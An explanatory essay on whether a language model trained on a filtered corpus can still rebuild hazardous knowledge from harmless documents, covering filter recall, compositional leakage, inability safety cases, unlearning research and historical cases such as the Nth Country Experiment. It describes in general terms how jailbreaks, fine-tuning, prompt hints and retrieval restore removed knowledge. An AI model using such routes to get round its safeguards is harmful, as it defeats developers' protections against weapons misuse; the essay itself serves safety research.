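# Can a model rebuild hazardous knowledge from harmless documents after its training data has been filtered?

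## What a document filter removes and what it leaves

Pretraining data filtering deletes documents on a dangerous subject from a language model's training text to keep the model from learning that subject. The remaining documents still cover general biology, chemistry, computing and laboratory practice, and a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from them. Researchers have measured the filters fairly well but know much less about what a model can rebuild afterwards.

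A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, the model goes through an enormous collection of documents (the corpus) and predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The model gains knowledge because it improves these predictions. For example, it learns chemistry because that helps it predict the text of chemistry textbooks. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and decline certain requests, but most of its knowledge of the world comes from pretraining.

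A document-level filter works on the corpus before training, keeping or deleting each document as a whole depending on whether it classes the document as hazardous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave an unusually full description of one they built for a corpus of about 410 million web documents. They had a language model extract technical terms from some 15,000 research papers that experts had labelled as close to biological-weapons knowledge, and ended with a list of 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The pipeline can delete the rest or send them to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each document is to be hazardous. Even the fullest version added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. *Position* (2026), a paper on how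 censors could misuse such methods, points out that keyword matching easily removes particular facts or events, while a classifier can also catch more abstract ideas.

### Why a developer would want an ignorant model

Most safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop the model from revealing it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, but users get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering a refusal. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a small set of new examples until it stops refusing. Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject after pretraining, has worked little better. Rathi and Radford (2026) review this work in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

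The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that serves its model over the internet can screen inputs and outputs, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither and cannot recall the copies. This is why a model that never learned hazardous material is appealing. EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory behind much of the work on the paper *Deep Ignorance*, argued in an accompanying blog post that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with something it knows nothing about.

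A user can restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text, if they can find enough of it, or by pasting the text into the prompt. Both methods require the attacker to supply the material. An attacker would not need to supply it if the model could rebuild the knowledge from its harmless training data, so this kind of leakage deserves separate study.

### Recall and precision

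Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents in the corpus that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous.

Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 200 hazardous ones, and a filter deletes 190 of them along with 190 harmless documents. The filter's recall is 190 out of 200, or 95 percent, and its precision is 190 out of 380, or 50 percent. Ten hazardous documents stay in the corpus.

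A developer can usually raise recall by deleting documents on weaker suspicion, but this lowers precision. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues reached a recall of 98 percent on test documents, with a precision of 58 percent on one test set and 44 percent on another that also contained general web pages. This trade-off is reasonable if harmless documents are plentiful and removing hazardous ones matters a great deal.

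The 98 percent recall is an estimate from a labelled sample, because nobody knows how many hazardous documents the corpus of 410 million contains. It applies to the whole corpus only if the corpus resembles the sample. The hazardous part of the sample consisted mostly of scientific papers, and a filter may do worse when the same knowledge appears in a lecture transcript or an exam question, so the team widened the sample by having a language model rewrite papers in such forms. Even with 98 percent recall, a filter would leave about 8,200 hazardous documents in the corpus if one document in a thousand were hazardous. Recall also measures how many hazardous documents are removed, not how much hazardous knowledge, and one surviving document may repeat everything that a hundred deleted ones contained.

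### Testing for a hazard without publishing it

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, serving medicine, industry or defence as well as attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts this knowledge into levels, from general science through expert knowledge to operational instructions for a weapon. Publishing questions about the instructions would spread them, so the benchmark tests expert knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge.

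The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the most common proxy benchmark in this field. A proxy benchmark tests harmless knowledge that tends to go with a dangerous skill, instead of the skill itself. WMDP has four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and it cost more than $200,000 to develop.

Li and colleagues' benchmark tests factual knowledge, not whether a model can plan a project, troubleshoot a failed experiment or carry anything out. They accept that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. Compositional leakage casts doubt on that inference, because a model that fails to recall a fact when asked may still be able to derive it,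 given time to reason and a task that requires it.

### Elicitation and the inability argument

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through better prompts, long reasoning, tools or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents it as a guard against underestimating a model. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. A failed test therefore reflects both the model's ability and the elicitation effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats any capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about the test set-up only.

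This matters because developers base safety claims on such tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case based on inability, the claim that the system cannot do the dangerous thing even with every safeguard removed. A control argument depends on the safeguards holding, and a trustworthiness argument depends on the system behaving well although it could do harm.

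To argue that a system is unable to enable serious harm, a developer first identifies the easiest ways it could do so. The developer turns each into proxy tasks, tests the system on them with strong elicitation, and argues that a system that fails the tasks would also fail at the real activity. Each step can fail. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier treatment, adds that the system must remain incapable while users modify it, and that the testers must be about as good as the users at finding dangerous strategies. The paper concedes that the last condition could be hard to justify.

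*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which hold that a model is not capable of causing the harm in question. Those arguments have since weakened. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Filtering could let developers argue inability again for one subject while the model improves at everything else, but only if those improvements do not restore the model's knowledge of that subject.

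### Three ways in which knowledge survives

Suppose a bakery keeps its honey cake recipe secret, and a developer wants a model that cannot produce the recipe. The developer filters the training data, deleting every document the filter recognises as giving the recipe.

If a filter is meant to remove every recipe for a particular cake, it may still miss a forum post that gives the full recipe but calls the cake by a family nickname. The model then learns the recipe directly from that post. This is missed-document leakage, and a filter with higher recall would reduce it.

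The corpus also contains a long travel memoir in which the narrator, on one page, watches the baker brown the butter and leave the batter overnight. No sensible labeller would call the memoir a recipe, and deleting it would discard several hundred pages to remove two sentences. Fragment leakage is the knowledge that a model picks up from such passages. The remedy is a finer filter that removes passages or single tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

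Even if the developer also removes the forum post and the two sentences, a newspaper review still describes the cake's nutty taste and close crumb. One cookbook explains that browned butter tastes nutty, another describes what a night's rest does to a batter, and a third gives the usual proportions for honey cakes. None of them mentions the bakery's method. A good cook with these sources could get close to the recipe, and perhaps a model could too. That would be compositional leakage, which is knowledge or skill that a model infers or assembles from documents that are not hazardous individually. A better filter would not help, because the developer wants to keep the cookbooks.

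Foreign-language text in English corpora is a real example of the simpler routes. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) examined corpora that developers had presented as English. Less than 1 percent of the text was in other languages, but in the largest corpora that came to hundreds of millions of tokens. One of these, C4, had already been filtered by a classifier meant to keep only English text. Most of the stray lines were wholly foreign, like missed documents, and the next most common type mixed English with another language, much like fragments. No single foreign language made up more than 0.05 percent of the training data of T5, a model trained on C4. Even so, T5's internal representations supported better part-of-speech labelling in German and Portuguese than those of a model deliberately trained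 on many languages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also unexpectedly learned basic French from short quotations in English pages.

Stray text does not explain every such case. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied models that each learned from one language, and audited their corpora for contamination. It found that accidental English made up about 0.1% of the larger corpora, too little to explain the models' cross-lingual ability. This does not demonstrate compositional leakage, since languages share structure in a way that a recipe and a cookbook may not. But the method is useful because it sets an upper limit on contamination, then checks whether the ability is greater than that much contamination could explain.

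The way developers build filters also gives reason to expect trouble. They divide knowledge into a forget domain, which the model should not know, and a retain domain, which it should keep. Rathi and Radford used medicine and the closely related field of biology as harmless examples. Their classifier recognises text *about* the forget domain. They acknowledge that some text improves a model's skill in a domain without containing any of that domain's knowledge, and this kind of classifier has no basis for removing such text.

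### The surviving share

Raw test scores are a poor guide to how much knowledge a filter has left, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. The surviving share corrects for this:

surviving share = (filtered model's score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered model's score − chance)

The filtered and unfiltered models take the same test. Suppose each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent on average. If the unfiltered model scores 65 percent and the filtered model 35 percent, the surviving share of the knowledge is (35 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25), or one quarter. Without the correction for chance, the share would appear to be 35 ÷ 65, or more than half. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses the same correction and reports a 33 percent reduction relative to chance, which corresponds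 to a surviving share of about two thirds.

The figure's accuracy depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. They therefore built stricter versions of the test. But a test that allows only quick answers will underestimate the surviving share if the filtered model needs long reasoning to reach an answer that the unfiltered model remembers.

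The share of hazardous knowledge that survives filtering also doesn't show how it survived. If a quarter survives, all of it could come from hazardous documents the filter missed, and a better filter would remove it. But the model could also have rebuilt all of it by combining harmless documents, which a better filter would not prevent.

One question is whether a filter's recall, however high, can support a claim that a model lacks a capability. A University of Oxford press release (2025) on the *Deep Ignorance* work drew that inference, stating that with the unwanted knowledge removed, the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Another question is how to measure compositional leakage separately from the leakage that a better filter would stop.

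## Theory: why perfect recall does not prove that a capability is absent

The Oxford press release concluded that the model could not acquire the skill because the developers had removed the unwanted knowledge from its training corpus. Inferring a fact about a model from a fact about its corpus is sometimes sound, and writing the argument out in full makes it easier to see when.

### The argument and its four premises

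In the inability template of Goemans and colleagues, a step called substitution replaces a claim about real activities with a claim about similar proxy tasks. The developer must then defend the side-claim that the proxy tasks represent the real activities, and must also list defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail despite the evidence.

An argument from recall is a bolder substitution. It replaces "the model lacks the skill" with "the filter removed nearly all the hazardous documents", and it needs four side-claims, or premises:

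1. The developer estimated recall correctly.
2. The hazardous text that got past the filter, in missed documents or in short passages, is too little to teach the skill.
3. This model cannot infer the skill from the harmless text that remains.
4. Nothing that reaches the model later, through prompts, tools or further training, fills the gap.

Premise 1 concerns recall, which also helps with premise 2 because it determines how many hazardous documents remain. Even 100 percent recall has no bearing on premises 3 and 4, which concern the harmless text and whatever the model receives after pretraining.

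Published inability arguments rest on capability tests instead, and none of the evidence in the template concerns the training corpus. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects most of the effort in an early inability argument to go into justifying the capability thresholds and the validity of the tests. Google DeepMind has published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argues that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of top humans and awareness of the model's own situation, then uses proxy tasks to argue that the model lacks at least one.

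*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* allows in a footnote that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system instead of on tests. An argument from recall would be of this type, but it would require understanding what the model does with the text it keeps.

### How much a recall figure establishes

Even premise 1 can be hard to check from outside, because developers sometimes publish a score that mixes recall with precision. Anthropic reported an F1 score of 0.94 for the classifier it ran over its whole pretraining corpus. (A stronger classifier scored 0.96 but cost too much to run at that scale.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

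F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A filter with an F1 score of 0.94 could miss none of the hazardous documents or up to about a ninth of them, depending on its precision. Its recall would be perfect if its precision were about 89 percent, and about 89 percent if its precision were perfect.

A developer can also check the filter by reading a random sample of the documents it kept. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them and find nothing hazardous. If a share p of the kept documents were hazardous, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the kept documents are hazardous. If the filter kept a billion documents, up to about a million of them could still be hazardous.

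To lower the limit to a thousand documents in a billion, reviewers would have to check a sample of about three million and find nothing hazardous. They could use their time better by concentrating on documents the classifier nearly deleted, but then they would have to assume that the remaining hazards are among them. Both methods depend on reviewers recognising hazardous documents, and reviewers look for documents that are hazardous individually, so they would pass a cookbook that supplied one step of the bakery's recipe.

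Document-level recall also does not count the short passages that cause fragment leakage, because the documents containing them were never listed as hazardous. Rathi and Radford concluded that models can learn a capability effectively from such passages.

### Two corpora with the same recall

Premise 3 is a different sort of claim, and recall cannot settle it, as a small example proves. The example uses an invented family from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). The forbidden fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, and a document is hazardous if it states that fact. The two corpora below contain three documents each.

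| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. | Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. |
| Harmless | Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. | Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. |
| Harmless | Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. | Camila Flores works as a banker. |

A filter deletes the hazardous document from each corpus and keeps the rest, so it has 100 percent recall and precision on both.

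In corpus A, the two remaining documents imply the deleted fact, given the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child. In corpus B they do not, because both documents can be true while the deleted fact is false, as when Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila is an unmarried banker without children.

Recall depends only on the hazardous documents and on what the filter did with them. These are the same for both corpora, so recall is the same too. But the harmless text implies the forbidden fact in only one corpus. A developer therefore cannot tell which case they are in from recall, or from any other statistic that depends only on those inputs. Adding a million unrelated documents to each corpus would not change this, and a better filter would not help, since this one already makes no mistakes.

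The rule about husbands and wives fails for stepchildren, so in a corpus about real families A would support only a strong guess. But a strong guess may be enough for someone who can check it.

### Deleting whatever implies the fact

Recall does not account for what logicians call deductive closure. The deductive closure of a set of statements contains the statements themselves and everything that follows from them by repeated use of a given set of rules. Wu and colleagues write the closure of a knowledge base K under rules R as Ω(K, R). The forbidden fact is in the closure of what remains of corpus A but not in the closure of what remains of corpus B.

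Wu and colleagues use the closure to separate two standards for unlearning. Removal is superficial if the model loses a fact but keeps others that imply it. It is deep if the fact k lies outside the closure of what the model retains (k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R), where U is the set of facts removed). In the logical theory of forgetting, *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (2021) likewise defines forgetting as an operation on a deductively closed set, whereas a document filter operates only on the sentences that people wrote down.

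A developer might therefore try to delete the supporting material too. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, calls this material the forget-closure of a result. It includes direct statements of the result, paraphrases, the intermediate lemmas that lead to it, longer chains of reasoning that end in it, and other formulations with the same answer. The forget-closure is traced backward from a result to whatever supports it, unlike the deductive closure, which is traced forward from a set of statements to their consequences.

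Yang's paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment to test whether a model can rediscover a theorem after losing its forget-closure. The model would keep a permitted set of axioms and tools. The theorem must be derivable from these, or the test would be pointless, so deleting an entire forget-closure, as Yang defines it, would not prove that the knowledge was absent. To prove that, a developer would also have to delete axioms, which for a hazardous skill in biology or chemistry are the general science the model is supposed to know.

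*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a toy model that has six basic properties: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer forbids tigers and deletes the concept perfectly, the model still has "big", "striped" and "cat", which together define a tiger. Deleting "striped" would stop the model from rebuilding the concept but would also damage its concept of a zebra, and deleting "cat" would leave it unable to identify cats.

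To stop a model from deriving a fact, a developer needs to break each chain of reasoning that leads to it in only one place. Even this can require many deletions and damage other knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained language models on 700 facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules linking the family relationships, then tried to make them forget one relationship at a time. Blocking every derivation of a single fact could require removing more than ten facts. Usually more than one minimal set of deletions would work, and for over half of the facts the team found between six and seventeen such sets. None of the four unlearning methods could remove at least 80 percent of a set while preserving 80 percent of everything else; the best result preserved 77 percent. On the larger models, one of the better methods preserved most biographical facts, such as jobs, but only about 60 percent of the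 family relationships, the subject closest to the target.

Newer methods choose their deletions more carefully. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched each model for chains of facts that would support 100 target facts about Harry Potter characters. They compared three sets of facts to remove from Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. With one unlearning method, removing only the target facts scored 0.387 out of 1 for weakening the supporting chains and left 93 percent of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Removing every supporting fact they had found raised the score to 0.999 but left only 20 percent of the nearby answers unchanged. Two other methods left none unchanged.

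The team's own method is to remove a minimum cut, the smallest set of facts that breaks every known chain. It preserved 84 percent of the nearby answers, with a score of 0.583. But a cut can only break chains that somebody has found. Searching Gemma produced 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 from a map of the characters' relationships that the team built from the books. On a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of target facts rose from 50 to 200.

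These experiments erased knowledge from finished models, and some of the damage may come from crude erasing tools. Leaving a document out of pretraining does not push the weights away from anything, so a filter might do less harm to neighbouring knowledge. But the logical problem is the same for both, and it is probably worse in science than in a family tree. Wu and colleagues knew all 48 rules for their family tree, whereas nobody has a complete list of the inferences a capable model can make from a chemistry textbook. Even benchmarks built to test such inferences cover only some forms of them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, tests whether a deleted fact can be recovered through formal rules of inference or through an alias that the deletion overlooked.

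### Why common knowledge survives

General science is also hard to delete because so many documents repeat it. Suppose a skill requires six components, each harmless by itself, and a filter aimed at hazardous documents happens to delete 95 percent of the documents that contain each component. This is a very high estimate, since a precise filter would keep nearly all of these documents.

If n documents carry a component and the filter's decisions are independent, the chance that it deletes all n is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one document survives for every component is (1 − 0.95ⁿ)⁶.

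| Documents per component | Average number surviving | Chance that one given component survives | Chance that all six survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 7% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 99.996% | 99.98% |

The same filter breaks up the set 93 percent of the time when the knowledge is rare, but almost never when the knowledge is ten times as common. With 200 documents per component, the filter would have to delete about 99.5 percent of them to keep the chance that the set stays intact at 7 percent.

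The weakest assumption is that the filter removes or misses each document independently. A filter that deletes every document containing a certain technical term may remove a whole component, however many documents carry it, and then the true chance that all six survive is much lower than the table suggests. Even if a component survives, the model may not learn it, because it may need to see a fact many times before it can use it. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the model needs all six components. If the model can replace one with something else it knows, losing that component does not help the developer.

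The developer's best target is a component that is rare and that little else depends on. Removing it completely would break the skill with little other loss, for the same reason that a minimum cut loses less than deleting every supporting fact. But somebody has to know that the component is critical, and finding it does not raise ordinary recall figures, since its documents are harmless.

### Knowledge that arrives after training

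Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind address premise 4. They use "ununlearning" to mean putting knowledge into a model through its prompt, whether the model once had that knowledge or never learned it. They argue from examples, without an experiment. They assume that unlearning works perfectly and leaves a model the same as one that never saw the forbidden data, so their argument applies directly to filtering, which at its best also produces such a model.

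In the animal example, a user could tell the model that a certain word means a big, striped cat. The model already knows about cats, size and stripes, so it can then answer questions about tigers. The user has supplied one short definition and no forbidden text. This makes premise 4 harder to defend, because a small hint can be enough when the model can infer the rest. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen prompts and responses.

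O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) predicts the same weakness in its own method, which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network. The paper presents removal as one of several layers of defence.

Further training can close the gap with little text. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. The largest filtered model matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after about 100,000 tokens of additional training, roughly the length of a novel. A second technique, which pushed the model away from medical text during pretraining, raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only about a hundredth of a percent of the text used in pretraining. Matching the loss does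 not mean the model recovered every medical skill, but it makes it hard to be confident that the gap will last. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, an online thread about the *Deep Ignorance* work, O'Brien reported that none of the defences the team tested withstood attacks combining fine-tuning with text retrieved into the prompt.

The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* already accounts for this problem by requiring that a system fail its proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to succeed at them, for example on human demonstrations. A filter's recall is fixed before pretraining starts, so it cannot reflect anything that happens later.

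### Is everything derivable from general science?

In the same thread, a commenter objected that a filtered model might fail a direct question about something dangerous but still work out the answer from first principles if a user described the physical effect they wanted. A broader version of this objection is that people discovered every hazardous technique by starting from knowledge that was not itself hazardous, and a sufficiently capable model could do the same. If so, no developer could ever show that a capability was absent without removing all science from the training data.

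This overstates what general knowledge implies. The discoverers ran experiments as well as reasoning from what they had read, and many of the facts they found could have turned out otherwise. A model cannot work out who Wyatt's mother is from what remains of corpus B, however long it reasons, because the information is not there. A model that can run experiments, or direct a person who can, may obtain such facts, but that is a failure of premise 4.

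For facts that general science does imply, the important question is how much work it takes to derive them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Standard formal theories of knowledge assume that anyone who knows some facts also knows all their logical consequences, which is true of nobody. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, although the rules determine the answer. Finding perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Aaronson also gives an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. Both answers contain the same information, but finding the factors takes more work.

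Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of repairing the formal theories. One of them, algorithmic knowledge, suits language models well because it defines what an agent knows as what the agent's own procedure can compute. Information theory has a similar gap. Its classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, so by those measures a derivation adds no information to its premises. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. For such an observer, a derivation that someone else has already worked out can be very valuable. Deleting the documents that contain it therefore deprives a model of information, even if the harmless text implies every line.

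The reply about the effort a derivation takes seems right, but it weakens the claim a developer can make. The developer can say only that the model cannot reach the capability within a certain amount of computation and help, not that the model lacks it. The weaker claim is still useful. A derivation that would take a specialist team years gives no practical help to a novice, so a filter succeeds if the model can no longer recall an answer and reaching it would require such a derivation.

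The effort needed to work out an answer can change abruptly. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors besides itself and 1. This is generally hard to tell by hand for large numbers, but anyone who notices the final zero can answer in a moment. Similarly, a user's hint could give a filtered model an easy route to hazardous knowledge, and a newer model could find one without the hint. A developer may test a model for weeks without finding that route. Any claim about how much effort a model needs should therefore specify the model, the tools and how hard testers tried to elicit the capability. Choosing tests that reveal the effort needed is a problem of measurement rather than filtering.

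### When recall is informative

Recall is most informative to a developer when the knowledge is arbitrary, the model can derive little, and it runs without tools or further training. A password is the clearest case. Nothing in a textbook implies it, so premise 3 holds almost automatically, and premise 4 also holds if nobody can supply the password later. The developer then has to find out whether any copies got past the filter, and recall helps answer that.

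Few facts are that isolated. In the invented families of Wu and colleagues, no rule in the set implies a person's birth year. But Wu and colleagues generated each child's birth year from the mother's, to make the families realistic, and chose people's jobs to suit the period in which they lived. If someone's stated birth year were deleted, a model would lose the exact answer but could still make a decent estimate from the mother's birth year or the person's job.

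Practical skills usually mix both types of knowledge. General cookbooks explain why the baker browns the butter for the honey cake, but they do not give the oven temperature the bakery settled on after years of trials. High recall is fairly good evidence that a model's answers will not include that temperature, but poor evidence that they will leave out browning the butter. A cook with an oven can then find a temperature that works in a few afternoons of testing.

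## Historical cases: people who assembled restricted or unknown knowledge from open sources

People combined harmless documents into new knowledge long before language models existed. The best-known cases come from medicine and nuclear weapons policy and give some idea of how much skill, time and outside help the work takes.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's disease based on other people's papers. The disease makes blood vessels in the fingers spasm in the cold, cutting off the blood supply. One group of papers showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other changes. Another described blood changes that might help people with Raynaud's, some of whom have unusually viscous blood. Together, they suggested that fish oil might relieve the disease. Swanson (1987), in *Two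 medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found that no citations marked the connection.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern. One literature links A to B and another links B to C, so anyone who reads both can suspect a link between A and C. If the two literatures do not cite each other, and other authors rarely cite them together, nobody may have noticed that link. Swanson and Smalheiser expect many such gaps, because scientists keep splitting into specialties small enough for one person to follow. Doubling the number of specialties from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to almost two million.

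In 1988 a team at Albany Medical College reported a trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Swanson welcomed the report in a letter as support for the method. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) gave the full results. After six weeks on fish oil, patients exposed to cold took a median of 46.5 minutes to develop symptoms, up from 31.3 minutes at the start. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another illness. In this group, the researchers could no longer provoke symptoms at a later visit in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. The trial was small and the result modest, and PeaceHealth's *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)* still gives fish oil two stars out of three, the rating for "contradictory, insufficient, or preliminary" evidence.

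The trial was necessary because the two literatures did not logically imply that fish oil would help patients. Fish oil could thin the blood and still do nothing for them. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this, and say that they aim to point out links worth investigating, not to prove them. A good guess is still useful because a researcher can use it to decide which experiment to run first, and this would also be true of a guess about something hazardous.

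Swanson and Smalheiser list seven examples of such links. One connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links, and more than 12 research groups later reported a deficiency in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took magnesium. In two others, researchers had already connected the main subjects, and Swanson and Smalheiser added new intermediate links. They do not say how many promising combinations failed, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often.

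Swanson and Smalheiser's software, ARROWSMITH, compared the titles of articles in two literatures and listed the words they shared, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then had to decide which shared words pointed to a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser write that this requires "a high level of subject expertise".

Unlike a medical researcher in 1986, a language model has probably been trained on both of the literatures Swanson connected, so it does not depend on somebody thinking to read them together. It may still lack the judgement to pick out the few connections that matter, and Swanson's success is no evidence either way on whether it has that judgement.

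### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources alone. Unlike the benefits of fish oil, this was knowledge that the government was trying hard to protect. Analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to acquire nuclear weapons.

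According to a reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Both had recently finished doctorates in physics and had no background in weapons. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified reports in its library, but were told to avoid all classified material. The laboratory expected the project to take one year, but it took almost three. Much of the work was part-time, and it totalled about three person-years.

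The organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a raised eyebrow could not reveal that they were on the right track. But the physicists did not work from documents alone. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe a test they wanted to run and send the description through an intermediary to experienced weapon designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A model that has only been trained on a filtered corpus gets no such feedback.

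Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of later publications to draw on.

Accounts of the outcome conflict. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer who edited the project's report, told the team after its last briefing that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Frank also told officials that the experiment had succeeded. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) cites a critique in the same report by two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. They wrote that the laboratory's own calculations differed from some of the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein observes that nothing in the summary report implies that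 anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned. Government censors removed most of the technical content from both sides of the argument, so outsiders cannot determine which side was right.

Nobody built the device. The final "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, and the team never had to obtain the nuclear material or manufacture any parts. An appendix to the report estimated that facilities for producing the material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Frank argued in the briefings that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding is much harder to transfer. Part of that understanding is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. The experiment supports a narrower claim than Nautilus's conclusion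 that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of compositional leakage than it first appears. The physicists recorded "possible security leaks" they found at the laboratory and in published work, so some of the open literature may have contained secrets that should never have been published. In training data, this would be missed-document or fragment leakage. Censors removed the details of the leaks, and the bibliography is still classified, so nobody outside the government can tell how much the physicists worked out themselves and how much they found already written down.

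### The Progressive case

The physicists needed security clearances although they were reading public documents, because US law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment they created it. In 1979 the government tried to apply the same law to Howard Morland, a journalist who had written an article about how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that much of the material had never been public, and also that it could censor public information that became dangerous once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it.

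In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the article. He found that it contained important concepts missing from the public literature and was more comprehensive and accurate than anything already published. He also reasoned that even if the facts were public, a writer would still have to separate relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and guess correctly where the sources run out. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine that millions of people could have seen without learning this.

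Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. A model could cause harm in the same way, by shortening a search that a competent team would eventually finish anyway, even if the model could not finish the search itself.

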